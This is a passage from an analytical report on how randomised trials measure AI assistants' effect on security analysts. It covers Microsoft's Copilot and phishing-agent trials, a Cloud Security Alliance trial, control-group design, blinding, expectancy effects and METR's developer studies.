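Edelman and colleagues had run the same kind of trial on 149 novices in October 2023. They required no security expertise and paid rates for basic IT skills. The novices came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers (Edelman 2024, *Selected Copilot Experiments*).

| Measure | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
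|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 3.54 | 3.97 | 2.87 | 3.84 |
| Incident report (of 5) | 3.15 | 3.13 | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| Response (of 5) | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.70 | 3.87 |
| All multiple choice (of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Key facts in summary (of 15) | 4.67 | 6.95 | 5.89 | 10.61 |

The novices' accuracy rose by 35%, five times the professionals' gain. Their adjusted time saving was 25.9%, close to the professionals' 23.1%, but it depends much more on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the control novices took only 5 minutes longer than the Copilot novices, partly because many in the control group gave up and guessed. The adjustment assumes that those who guessed could have reached the higher score by working longer, but some of them probably couldn't have.

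The results also depend on the researchers' decision to exclude participants who scored below random guessing. This is a reasonable check on effort, but they applied it after random assignment. In every column of the table, the three task scores add up to more than the total, perhaps because each average leaves out different people. Adding up the professionals' task scores would give a gain of about 4% instead of 7%. In Edelman's May 2024 slides, the novices' accuracy gain is 44%, not 35%. The white paper's novice results had already changed from those in a November 2023 draft, after changes to the data cleaning and essay grading, so the slides may still use the earlier figure.

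The last row is odd because, without Copilot, novices included more of the key facts in their summaries than professionals did, although the researchers used the same grading approach and the same 15 facts. Professionals may write shorter summaries. They may also have been working well below their normal standard, which would matter a great deal for a trial meant to measure how much AI helps experts.

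The white paper gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Security professionals routinely use dozens of tools, but Edelman and colleagues write that in this experiment "we gave them none of their standard tools." That seems to rule out the participants' own scripts and their employers' playbooks. The white paper does not mention web search or general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so we don't know whether control participants used them. If some did, the trial measured what Copilot adds to a console and a chatbot, and Copilot's advantage over the console alone would probably have been larger.

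### The trial with IT administrators

Bono and Xu described the control arm much more clearly in their October 2024 trial. They studied IT administrators, who do some of a defender's work because they control sign-ins and devices. They recruited 182 people through Upwork and analysed results for 181. Both arms used Entra and Intune, Microsoft's consoles for managing accounts and devices, which the researchers had filled with simulated data from a small organisation. The treatment arm also had the assistant, which Microsoft now called Security Copilot.

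Bono and Xu placed no restrictions on other tools, including web search and other AI. In the control group, 25% said afterwards that they had used some AI tool for the tasks, mostly ChatGPT. Bono and Xu therefore describe their result as the incremental benefit of Copilot over the consoles and everything else people chose to use. They do not mention playbooks or scripts, but the same general permission covers both. Participants could read the data but not change anything.

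Accuracy rose from 5.18 to 6.97 out of 11, a gain of 34.53%, and adjusted time fell from 63.1 to 44.3 minutes, or 29.79%. The gains varied greatly with the form of the question:

- In free-response tasks, such as summarising a user's sign-ins, Copilot users reported 146% more of the relevant facts and took 61% less time.
- Where participants had to select all the correct options from a list, accuracy rose by 22% and time fell by 24%.
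- On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the 12% gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Many of these administrators had little experience, so the 34.53% gain may not apply to professionals and isn't readily comparable with the 7% in the earlier trial. Ninety-three of the 181 had at most a year in device management, and 49 had at most a year in both device and identity management. Entra and Intune were hardly usual tools for them. More experienced participants tended to gain less accuracy, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is a good model of how to report a control arm, but it doesn't show how much the assistant would help an experienced team.

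The figures from both trials are out of date because they describe products built on models from 2024 or earlier. Microsoft still repeats the 49% and the 35% in *Security Copilot Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a brochure with references as late as November 2025. The company has also tested a newer agent that checks and improves an organisation's sign-in rules. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) randomly assigned 162 identity administrators to work with or without the agent. Those with the agent had 48% higher accuracy and took 43% less time.

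### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) covers work closer to an ordinary SOC shift. The Alliance, a non-profit, ran the trial in July and August 2025. Dropzone AI, which sells the assistant under test, commissioned the trial, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content of the research.

The researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security operations centre (SOC) work and incident response. Each investigated two alerts that a first check had flagged for a closer look. One concerned unauthorised access to files stored with Amazon Web Services, and the other a series of failed logins in Microsoft Entra. The control group worked manually in AWS GuardDuty, which detects threats in Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and searches security logs.

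According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the assisted group averaged 58 minutes on the first alert, 45% less than the control group's 105. On the second alert, the assisted group averaged 30 minutes, 61% less than the control group's 78.

The Alliance's other headline result is that assisted analysts were 22 to 29% more accurate, but accounts of it conflict. Dropzone AI gives scores of 97% with assistance and 68% without it for the first alert, and 85% and 63% for the second, so the gains would be 29 and 22 percentage points. The Cloud Security Alliance's (2025) press release reverses which alert had which gain. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, a trade press article, has the same scores for the assisted group but 86% and 81% for the control group, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points.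 Dropzone's scores fit the headline result better. The time savings are safer to rely on, because all three accounts agree on them.

The Alliance also reports that assisted analysts resisted fatigue better. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% in the control group and by 16% in the assisted group. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the second alert was of a different kind, and Dropzone may handle failed logins better than cloud storage.

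The press release describes the control participants as working "without automated assistance", which suggests that they had no playbooks. It does not mention web search, general chatbots or scripts. By the summer of 2025 many analysts would have had a chatbot open in another window, so the meaning of the 45 to 61% depends on whether the trial allowed this.

The Alliance and Dropzone compare people using Dropzone with people using GuardDuty and Sentinel, but do not say whether the assisted group also had those two consoles. If it did, the trial measured the effect of adding an assistant. If it didn't, the trial compared one product with two others, and part of the time saved may come from having the evidence in one place. Changes to how people work can also be confused with the effect of the AI's advice in other trials, including one in which Microsoft's phishing agent reordered the analysts'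 queue.

| Trial | Control group's console | Web search | General chatbots | Playbooks | Own scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Security, professionals and novices | Defender XDR | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Security Copilot, IT administrators | Entra and Intune | Allowed | Allowed, and 25% used some AI | Not restricted, not mentioned | Not restricted, not mentioned |
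| Dropzone AI | GuardDuty and Sentinel | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently none | Not stated |

### Does a shared console make a fair control?

A strong argument for Microsoft's trials is that both arms used the same console and data and received the same introduction, so only the assistant or chance could explain a difference in their results.

A SOC manager might object that the people in these trials had never seen the simulated organisation before. They had no playbooks of their own and nobody to ask, and they didn't know which accounts mattered or which odd-looking logins were routine. Real analysts know these things, so they would do much better without AI than the control group did.

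The usual reply is that randomisation puts this handicap in both arms, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. That is true only if the handicap costs both arms the same number of points. Let *h*₀ be the points that outsiders lose without the assistant and *h*₁ the points they lose with it. Then:

Gain measured with outsiders = gain for the real team + (*h*₀ − *h*₁)

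In the running invented example, a real team scores 70 with its usual tools and 82 when it also has the new assistant, a gain of 12. Suppose outsiders working in a bare console score 50 without the assistant and 74 with it. They score 20 points below the real team without the assistant but only 8 below with it, because the assistant explains much of what they don't know. The trial would measure a gain of 24 points, twice the real team's gain, even with flawless randomisation.

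The Copilot for Security results suggest the same thing. With Copilot, novices gained 2.52 points out of 15 and professionals gained 0.67. Professionals had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, since novices gained about 32% of the points they had been missing and professionals 11%. An assistant that makes up for missing knowledge will look better when participants lack more of it. This evidence is indirect, because novices lack general security knowledge as well as knowledge of the organisation. The IT administrator trial fits this pattern less well, because the more experienced participants saved more time on device management tasks than the less experienced ones (30.2% against 12.6%). However, that difference was not statistically significant and may come from the negative slope in the time adjustment.

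The error can also go the other way. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026) built an AI assistant inside a working SOC over more than a year. The more analysts shaped its behaviour to suit their work, the more comfortable they became with trusting its output, and productivity improved. An outsider who tries an assistant for two hours gets none of this benefit and also has to learn an unfamiliar console. For an assistant of this kind, *h*₁ could be larger than *h*₀, in which case a trial with outsiders would understate the gain.

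Sharing a console is therefore necessary for a good usual-tools control, but not sufficient. The trials are still useful to defenders who have to work in an unfamiliar console with little local knowledge, such as new employees and consultants who arrive after a breach. Edelman and colleagues reasonably describe their novice trial as a measure of what Copilot does for interns and new hires. The result can mislead when a vendor applies it to an established team.

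Studying established teams directly has its own problems. Edelman calls field experiments the gold standard but explains that privacy and the difficulty of measuring results led Microsoft to the laboratory. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared changes in incident resolution time at real SOCs as some of them adopted Copilot. Microsoft's brochure cites the study for a 30% reduction three months after adoption. These teams had all their usual tools and colleagues, but they had chosen to adopt Copilot. Bono, Grana and Xu warn that, because of this choice and other differences they could not observe, they cannot show that Copilot caused the change.

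As a compromise, researchers could recruit a SOC's own analysts and have them investigate copies of past alerts in their own console, with the assistant switched on for a random half. This would preserve the randomisation while letting the analysts use their usual scripts, documentation and playbooks. Edelman's slides list customers' employees among the research subjects Microsoft hoped to study next. The researchers would have to choose alerts that the analysts did not remember, and remove the old case notes from the documentation so that neither the analysts nor the assistant could look up the answers.

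## Separating the AI's advice from workflow changes and expectations

Even when a SOC's own analysts work in their own console, an assistant can change more than the advice they receive. It may reorder their queue or close alerts before anyone reads them, and it may come with a training session. The analysts also know they are working with AI, which can affect how hard they try and how carefully they check. When a treatment changes several things at once (a bundled treatment), a two-arm trial measures their combined effect on a team that has none of them. The result is much less informative for a team that already has some of them.

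*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* states that the arms should differ only in access to AI. This rule is hard to follow when the product is sold as a bundle. Researchers can instead add a component control, an arm that receives one part of the bundle without the rest. Comparing this arm with the ordinary control arm shows what that part contributes, and comparing it with the full treatment shows what the other parts add.

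### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

Many organisations ask their staff to report suspicious emails, and most of the emails they report are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads each reported email, labels it malicious or not and writes a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, randomly assigned to three arms.

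| Arm | Analysts | Order of the queue | Agent's verdicts and explanations | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden | None |
| Component control ("Blind") | 59 | Emails the agent flagged as malicious come first | Hidden | None |
| Full treatment ("Aware") | 56 | Emails the agent flagged as malicious come first | Shown | Yes, with the agent's accuracy |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts respond to its mistakes. Bono created each error by reversing the agent's verdict and attaching an explanation taken from a similar email in the other category.

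Every analyst sorted 25 emails. The agent labelled five of them "malicious", including one harmless email, and 20 "not malicious", including one malicious email. Both errors were planted. In the ordered queue, the five flagged emails came first. Analysts had to decide on each email in turn and could not go back. Analysts in the full treatment arm also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts are correct, which are exactly the proportions in the queue.

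In ordinary use, the product reorders emails and also closes the ones it judges harmless, so analysts never see those. In the trial, everyone sorted all 25 emails, so Bono calculated what would have happened if the analysts had seen only the flagged emails and the agent's verdict had stood for the rest.

### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The paper's appendix B defines this as the ratio of two rates:

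Assisted rate = *q* × *a* ÷ average minutes per flagged email

Control rate = *p* × *c* ÷ average minutes per email of any kind

Here *p* is the share of incoming emails that are malicious, and *c* is the share of those that the control group catches. *q* is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and *a* is the share of those that the assisted analysts confirm. For the original emails, *p* is 11/93, or about 12%, and *q* is 1. The control group's minutes include all the time spent on harmless emails, while the assisted group's include almost none.

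That difference accounts for most of the 6.5. A filter that removed every harmless email would leave 11 of the 93. An analyst who spent the same time on each email as before, and caught the same share of malicious ones, would then find about 8.5 times as many per minute (93 ÷ 11) without any advice from the AI. The reported figure is lower because the assisted analysts spent longer on each malicious email (2.8 minutes) than the control group spent on its average email (about 2.3 minutes). (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) The published averages give a ratio between 7.5 and 8, which roughly matches the reported result. The remaining gap probably arises because the formula uses only the time spent on correctly flagged emails, which the paper does not list.

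The factor also depends on how rare malicious emails are and how often the agent is right. Bono calculates that it would fall to 4.0 if 20% of reported emails were malicious. If 80% of the agent's flags were correct and it flagged 80% of malicious emails, roughly as in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the factor would be 5.0 with the original mix of emails. With both changes it would be 3.1. For a typical buyer, 5.0 is probably a better guide than 6.5.

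To divide up the gain, Bono applied the same removal of cleared emails to the component control's answers. About 83% of the gain came from ordering and removal, and 17% from the analysts' awareness of the agent, including its verdicts and explanations. Appendix B defines only the overall ratio, so it does not settle what the 83% is a percentage of. The natural reading is that it applies to the gain above 1, because a ratio of 1 means no gain:

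1. The gain above 1 is 6.53 − 1 = 5.53.
2. Ordering and removal account for 0.83 × 5.53 = 4.59 of it.
3. Ordering and removal alone therefore give a ratio of 1 + 4.59 = 5.59, or about 5.6.
4. Verdicts and explanations multiply that by 6.53 ÷ 5.59, or about 1.17.

If the percentages instead split the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two figures are about 4.7 and 1.4. Either way, the advice contributes much less than the filtering.

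Removal seems to matter far more than ordering. Analysts in the full treatment arm worked through all 25 emails. On average, they caught 88% of the four malicious emails that were correctly flagged, and 54% of them caught the one that was wrongly cleared. That made about 4.1 emails per analyst in 50.5 minutes, compared with about 4.1 in 56.9 minutes for the control group. The treatment arm therefore caught only 1.1 times as many per minute, and the difference in time was not statistically significant. With removal, the factor is 3.1 for the same mix of emails and the same error rate. Ordering alone therefore does little for a team that always finishes its queue, though it could help a team that runs out of time.

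The factor of 1.17 describes what verdicts add once someone has already ordered and filtered the emails. It also includes whatever the analysts gained from the accuracy briefing and from knowing that an AI was involved. Because the order comes from the verdicts, the two carry much of the same information. Analysts who saw the verdicts in a randomly ordered queue could have skimmed the cleared emails and recovered part of the benefit of ordering. The trial would have needed a fourth arm, with verdicts and a random queue, to measure this.

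### What the result means for a team that already has a filter

If a SOC already has a non-AI filter that removes harmless emails as well as the agent does, the agent multiplies the number of malicious emails the team finds per minute by about 1.17, an improvement of 17% rather than 550%. The agent would contribute more if the existing filter were weaker. If that filter removed half of the 82 harmless emails and no malicious ones, 52 emails would remain, and the team would already find about 1.8 times as many malicious emails per minute as a team without a filter. The agent's multiplier would then fall from 6.5 to about 3.7.

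Microsoft could reasonably reply that the filter is part of the product. The agent orders the queue by reading and judging each email, so AI does the filtering just as it writes the explanations. A customer buys both together, and many SOCs may have nothing comparable. For a team that handles reports in the order they arrive, a randomly ordered queue is a fair control, and the full gain is the relevant measure.

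This reply justifies the size of the gain for such a team, but the 6.5 still doesn't measure how much AI advice improves analysts' performance. The component control is useful here because readers with different starting points can each find a relevant figure in the same trial.

### Accuracy when the agent chooses the cases

Bono also reports a 77% gain in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93. The F1 score combines precision, the share of "malicious" decisions that are right, with recall, the share of malicious emails that analysts catch. Precision rose from 42% to 100%.

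The 100% precision was guaranteed because the agent made no mistakes on the original emails. Removal left only malicious emails, so analysts had no harmless ones to mislabel. An analyst who marked every email "malicious" without reading it would have had an F1 score of 1.0. Even with the control group's recall of 79%, perfect precision would give an F1 score of about 0.88. Most of the 0.40-point gain therefore comes from the choice of cases.

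The calculation with planted errors is more informative, because analysts could then go wrong by accepting a false flag. The assisted analysts' F1 score was 0.77, still well above the control group's 0.53. But the agent alone would have scored 0.80, because it was designed to have 80% precision and 80% recall. The analysts improved on its precision but lost recall by dismissing some correct flags. A SOC manager might also want to compare assisted analysts with the agent alone, which researchers can do with little extra work by scoring the agent's unaided verdicts.

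The planted errors also show that analysts trusted the agent too much when it cleared an email. Analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while controls missed 17% (P = 0.001). Each analyst saw only one such email, so this is roughly 26 misses among 56 people against 9 among 52. Seeing the verdicts also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw them correctly dismissed 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, against 65% for controls.

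Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without checking them, partly because they spent 53% longer on malicious emails than controls did. The extra time is weaker evidence than it seems, because most malicious emails came early in these analysts' queue, when they were still getting used to the task and probably working slowly. The component control group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its times would help show whether order explains the difference, but the paper compares only the other two arms. Better evidence is that analysts with verdicts called the wrongly flagged email malicious about as often as controls did (54% and 48%).

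The 46% also bears on whether to let the agent close emails without human review. Bono argues that having people review cleared emails has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But reviewers caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, and all of those would be missed without review. Reviewing 20 cleared emails took about 35 minutes and found, on average, half a malicious one. A busy SOC might reasonably skip that review, while an organisation that expects targeted attacks might keep it. The trial's claim that overall recall did not suffer also depends on whether the sample was large enough to detect a loss.

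### Who can work without knowing the arms

Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which arm, so that their hopes and opinions don't affect the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report blinding separately for participants, the staff who run the trial, those who assess the outcomes and those who analyse the data.

Data analysts are the easiest to blind, because a colleague can label the arms A and B until the analysis is complete. Staff who meet the participants usually know which arm each one is in, and a staff member who is enthusiastic about AI might give the treatment arm a warmer and fuller introduction. A recorded or scripted briefing reduces that risk.

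Graders matter most when the outcome is a written product such as an incident report. When participants only choose between "malicious" and "not malicious", as in the phishing trial, a computer can mark the answers. Some studies that compare AI systems with each other or with people offer good models for blinded grading. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists graded 120 transcripts under random codes without knowing the hypothesis or which system had produced each transcript, and nobody graded both transcripts from the same scenario. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) went further. It copied AI answers to a Thai bar exam into the same booklets that the human candidates used, shuffled them and did not tell the three examiners that any candidate was an AI.

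Writing style can still reveal AI use to graders. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, graders often commented that they suspected AI authorship. In a defender trial, researchers could have everyone enter findings in a fixed form, or have graders check each report against a list of facts. Both methods hide style, but they also leave clarity out of the score, which the assistant may also improve.

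Participants are the hardest to blind, because people who use an assistant know that they have one and would soon notice if its answers were useless. Zhang and colleagues write that no placebo for a language model exists, and acknowledge that their participants' expectations may have biased the results. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed said much the same.

Medical researchers have separated an AI's advice from workflow changes and expectations, using AI that does not converse. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel with a sham system. Only an observer could see the alerts, and the observer passed them on to the doctor, who did not know which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,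 in 34% of patients with the real system and 28% with the sham. The six-point gain therefore can't come from doctors knowing they had AI.

Another approach is to disguise the source of the advice. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) gave cardiologists 3,495 heart scans with a first assessment by either an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist). The cardiologists made the final assessment and guessed the source of the first. They guessed correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. The blinding index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 means perfect blinding. It was less than 0.09 in each arm, and researchers usually accept values from −0.2 to 0.2. The cardiologists made substantial changes to 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the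 sonographers'. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists also could not tell an AI's work from that of junior colleagues.

A SOC could copy this design if the assistant produces finished case notes. Analysts would receive notes in the same template, some written by the assistant and some by a junior colleague, and decide what to do next. The trial would then compare the quality of the AI's advice with that of a colleague's, rather than measure its gain over no advice.

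When participants must know their arm, researchers can still hide the study's overall design and aims from them, and hide the arms from the people who collect and analyse the data. *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* describes a trial that did both, although the doctors knew when they had AI. The phishing trial hid more from participants, because its control group saw no mention of AI.

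### Experiments with sham AI

To measure the effect of expectations alone, researchers have told people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Any change in performance is then an expectancy effect, meaning it comes from people's beliefs about the assistant rather than from its output.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. People who believed an AI was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better, and afterwards still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation is weak evidence of a placebo effect, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a high score.

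Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested performance more directly in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. Their participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. Each person did this with a sham AI switched on and with it switched off. They were told that the AI adjusted the pace of the task to their stress. With it on, they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 90.07% of the time instead of 89.35%. Telling some of them that the AI made people worse did not remove the effect. According to the statistical model, the differences are real, but they are only about 1% in both speed and accuracy.

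In the most recent of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse and told them for part of the session that AI was correcting the cursor. The students' expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but their speed and accuracy did not change detectably. Some nevertheless described the mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect as slight as the one Kloft and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

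On this evidence, expectancy probably explains little of the larger gains in defender trials. Microsoft's professionals scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions with Copilot for Security, and an expectancy effect of 1% would leave most of that gain unexplained. But the sham experiments used tasks that take seconds and need little persistence. An analyst who believes help is available might keep working on a difficult investigation for another half hour, and no sham experiment has tested that. Expectations are a greater problem for self-reported results. Software developers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up, so analysts' survey reports that an assistant saved them time are poor evidence that it did.

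### Discouraged and determined control groups

Beliefs can also change how the control group performs. Analysts who volunteer to try a new AI tool and then learn they must work without it may lose interest, which methodologists call resentful demoralisation. Others may try to prove they can do just as well without AI, which is called compensatory rivalry. *In randomization we trust?* traces both terms to Cook and Campbell.

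Let *e*₁ be the points that the treatment arm gains or loses because of its beliefs and feelings, and *e*₀ the same quantity for the control arm. Then:

Measured gain = gain from the assistant itself + (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

In the running invented example, the usual tools give a score of 70 and the new assistant raises it to 82, a gain of 12 points. With the same assistant, the measured gain rises to 15 if discouragement lowers the control group's score to 67, and falls to 9 if rivalry raises it to 73.

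Randomisation does not remove this problem, because people react to their assignment after they learn it. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives an example. If 80 of 100 volunteers prefer one of two treatments and researchers divide them evenly between the two, each arm will contain about 40 people with that preference and 10 with the other. The arms are balanced, but about 80% of one arm is pleased with its assignment and about 80% of the other is disappointed. The same would happen in a defender trial if most volunteers signed up to try the AI.

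The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Patient preferences and performance bias in a weight loss trial* describes interviews with participants who had hoped for a new programme but received usual care. One felt "spurred on" to make better use of that care, while another was "totally disgusted". A control group could contain both kinds of people, and their reactions might partly cancel out.

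Researchers can reduce these reactions by not telling the control group what the other arm receives. The phishing trial did this and also paid participants between $35 and $85 for good-faith work, depending on speed and accuracy, which gave participants in every arm a reason to try. Where ethics rules require full disclosure, researchers can promise the control group access to the assistant afterwards. In both arms, they can also ask about motivation and log active working time, which will usually show if the control group gave up early.

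### Is expectancy a distortion or part of real use?

Paskov and colleagues write that researchers can treat expectations either as a confound to remove or as part of realistic AI use. The argument for removing them is strongest when researchers want to compare models or apply a result elsewhere. Expectations depend on advertising, recent news and what the researchers say at the start, so a vendor could raise its measured gain by promoting the product more heavily, without improving it. Enthusiasm for a new tool may also fade after a few weeks, so a two-hour trial could overstate how much a SOC would gain over a year.

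However, no SOC will deploy an assistant without telling its analysts. If confidence in the tool makes them persist longer, that is a real benefit to the organisation. Beliefs can also do harm, because analysts who know that an AI has cleared an email may check it less carefully, as the missed phishing emails suggest. Hiding the source of the verdicts in a trial might conceal that danger. A manager deciding whether to adopt the assistant needs to know its total effect on people who know what they are using.

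The second argument is more convincing for adoption decisions, but it applies only to the treatment arm. Analysts at a SOC that has not bought an assistant have not recently volunteered for one and been turned down, so disappointment or rivalry in the control group distorts the result whatever the trial's purpose. Researchers should try to bring *e*₀ close to zero. Whether they should keep *e*₁ depends on the decision and on how long the effect lasts.

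A trial could also measure part of *e*₁ directly. The phishing trial could have included an extra arm that received the same verdicts and explanations, labeled as coming from a conventional filter. Any difference between this arm and the full treatment arm would come from the belief that the advice was from an AI. That difference may well be small. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not whether they followed its advice.

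## Control groups when defenders already use AI

Researchers can run a clean two-arm trial only if they control who has AI, and many defenders now use it in their ordinary work. Taking AI away from the control arm makes its work unlike a normal shift, but if the arm keeps its AI, the trial measures only incremental uplift, which is the benefit beyond the AI defenders already use.

In our invented example, the new assistant adds 12 points over the usual tools alone but only 4 over the older assistant. If researchers let the control group choose its own tools and half its members use the older assistant, the measured gain is 8 points. If they repeat the trial a year later, when everyone uses the older assistant, the gain falls to 4, although the new assistant is as good as before. Results from different years are comparable only if researchers report how much AI each control group used.

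### How widely defenders use AI

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 respondents by the security training company SANS Institute, found that 79% of security operations centres (SOCs) use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 38% use their vendors' AI tools as supplied, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own. Analysts often take up AI individually, with no agreed way of using it or checking its output.

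In the second survey, the SANS Institute (2026) polled 536 security and IT practitioners. Active use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78% in a year (*As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks*, Journal of Accountancy). Only 27% described their deployment as mature, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats.

These figures probably overstate how many analysts have a modern assistant. "AI or machine learning" includes software that ranks alerts and spots unusual activity, which SOCs used long before chatbots, and companies that sell security products sponsored the second survey. But even a much lower figure would undermine the assumption that a control group starts without AI. The 36% also matters because researchers can copy a defined workflow into a control arm. Where analysts choose their own tools, "usual AI use" may differ between analysts.

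Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Nineteen of them used language models at least several times a week. Four of the six managers and security chiefs used the models daily, but none of the seven analysts did, and three of the analysts used them only monthly. Thurner and colleagues recruited people with experience of language models, so the interviews don't show how common such use is.

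Most of the practitioners valued language models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat information. A majority rejected them for core decisions, such as whether an incident is an attack. If that pattern is typical, banning AI would handicap a control group more in a trial that scores written reports than in one that scores decisions about alerts.

### Ten months of questions at eSentire

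The most detailed record of AI use in a working SOC comes from eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' systems around the clock. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 eSentire analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered after an internal announcement and could use the model however they liked, but could not give it confidential data. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's internal systems.

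About 31% of the questions were about commands, typically what a line of computer instructions did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% were about code and scripts. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, reports that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. The analysts mostly wanted explanations and made the decisions themselves.

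Use of the model grew steadily but varied widely among analysts. Four analysts used it in May 2023 and 25 in February 2024, and the daily number of questions rose from fewer than 10 to more than 30. One analyst asked about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 were in the low-use group, and some asked fewer than five.

These analysts were volunteers at one company, so the record does not show how many analysts elsewhere use AI. Singh and colleagues also did not measure whether the model improved anyone's work. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the record is more useful as evidence of habits than of what AI can do. It shows that a control arm keeping "its usual AI" could include one person who consults a model all day and many who rarely use one. The new assistant might add little for the heavy user and a lot for the others, and the trial would report an average of these effects.

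Researchers can easily overlook the ban on confidential data. If they gave the control group an unrestricted chatbot and let participants paste in whole logs from a simulated organisation, that group would have more AI help than the eSentire analysts had at work. The researchers would then underestimate the new assistant's incremental uplift.

### METR's trials of software developers

The best-documented attempts to take AI away from people who already use it are two trials by METR. The participants were experienced programmers working on open-source software rather than on security tasks.

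*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. When AI was prohibited, they could not use generative AI, but could still use search engines with some AI built in.

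The developers completed 246 tasks, and took 19% longer on those where they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the developers' deep knowledge of large, mature projects, which left less for AI to contribute, and partly to the unreliability of the AI. The result therefore provides little evidence about people working with unfamiliar code, and no direct evidence about security analysts.

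METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial and group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
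| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean developers worked faster. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect as well as with a substantial speedup. METR still thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what the developers said in interviews.

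### What happens when people refuse to work without AI

The main problem in the second trial was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

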